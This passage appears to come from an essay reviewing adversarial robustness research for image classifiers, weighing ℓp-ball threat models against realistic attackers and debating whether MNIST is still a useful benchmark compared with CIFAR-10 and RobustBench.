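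Attackers differ in what they may submit. The most restricted attacker receives an image and may change it only in ways that nobody could detect. Another may alter it visibly as long as the content survives. Others may choose their own starting image if it looks normal or contains some required content, and the least restricted may submit anything. The ε-ball describes an attacker of the most restricted kind and uses a norm as a proxy for human perception.

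One of their examples is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade a program that recognises copyrighted video. The match has to remain watchable, but the viewers want the stream to succeed and will tolerate cropping, a wide border or a recording filmed from a television screen. These changes are very large in any pixel norm, and Gilmer and colleagues report that people already use them. Similarly, a forger who wants a machine to misread the amount on a cheque can write badly, and has no reason to start from someone else's digit and keep every pixel within 0.3 of its original value.

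The argument for the artificial problem is that it is precise enough for other researchers to prove a claim wrong. Mądry and colleagues had reported a median ℓ2 distance above 5 for their MNIST network, and Schott and colleagues reduced it to 1.4 with an attack that uses no gradients. In *RobustBench*, Croce and colleagues report that AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the published figure for almost all the defences tested. One network had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, but this fell to 7.40% when they gave the attack's gradient-free component 30 restarts instead of one. A claim to resist "realistic" changes would be much harder to refute, because its supporters could always dispute whether a given image counts as realistic.

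Galloway and colleagues acknowledge that ℓ∞ makes comparisons convenient when the field has few other standards, but warn that comparing single scores rewards defences that fit one threat model too closely. The ℓ0 results for the adversarially trained network support this concern.

Precision doesn't answer the objection about security, since a well-defined problem can still be the wrong one. It does justify studying the ball for other reasons, and the two sides partly agree on this. Gilmer and colleagues criticise only work motivated by security. In their closing remarks, which Boing Boing's *hot dog or not* (2019) reprinted, they say that errors found by optimisation "are still just errors and are worth removing if possible", and they recommend presenting such research as a contribution to machine learning in general. Croce and colleagues likewise point to uses of ℓp robustness outside security,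 such as making networks easier to interpret or to adapt to new tasks.

### Is MNIST too easy?

Tramèr and colleagues suggest in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that MNIST results don't always carry over to harder tasks because photographs can't be defended by a method as simple as rounding pixel values. The training method that gave Mądry and colleagues more than 89% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 gave them 46% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of only 8/255. ABS did worse still, classifying only 54% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly in a preliminary test by Schott and colleagues.

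Rankings of methods can also change with the dataset. When De Bartolomeis and colleagues compared certified with adversarial training, the method that did better on digits did worse on photographs.

*RobustBench* covers neither MNIST nor Fashion-MNIST. Its leaderboards use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and ImageNet at 4/255. Croce and colleagues also warn that researchers have tested new attacks so often on the same two public networks per dataset that some attacks may now fit those networks too closely. Their warning is about the choice of networks and applies to CIFAR-10 as much as to MNIST.

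Tramèr and Boneh argue against abandoning MNIST, which still poses an unsolved problem. Thresholding makes ℓ∞ attacks easy to resist but hinders a network that must also resist ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. They add that failure on such simple images raises doubts about extending current defences to more complex ones. Schott and colleagues also considered MNIST unsolved in 2018. They would consider it solved only if a network had at least 99% clean accuracy and its adversarial examples looked to people as if they could belong to either class.

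MNIST can make a method look worse than it would on photographs, as well as better, so failure on MNIST is weaker evidence of failure elsewhere than it seems. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh's max strategy scored 61.1% against ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks together, about 5 points below the best possible 66.2%. On MNIST it fell more than 19 points short. The comparison isn't exact, because the CIFAR-10 test involved two norms instead of three, but the threshold filters that masked the gradients on MNIST depend on nearly black-and-white images.

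A better argument for using small images is that researchers can check more of their claims. Exact verification is feasible on MNIST at ε = 0.1. But Croce and colleagues say that exact methods don't scale to large enough networks, and their leaderboard lists only upper bounds on robust accuracy. This is still a reason to use MNIST in 2026, because Murray's study of rounding errors and the comparison of SOCP-cert with α,β-CROWN both needed networks small enough for proofs.

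Human checks are also affordable. Sharif and colleagues paid each participant one dollar for about six minutes' work, or $399 for roughly 10,000 labels, before any fees. Tramèr and colleagues published their altered digits with the judges' labels, so anyone can test a new MNIST defence for excess invariance without recruiting more people.

Fashion-MNIST images are the same size as MNIST images, so labelling them should take about as much work, and their grey pixels make rounding to black or white a far less useful shortcut. Fashion-MNIST would be a natural dataset for repeating the multi-norm experiments, which Schott and colleagues and Tramèr and Boneh ran only on MNIST and CIFAR-10.
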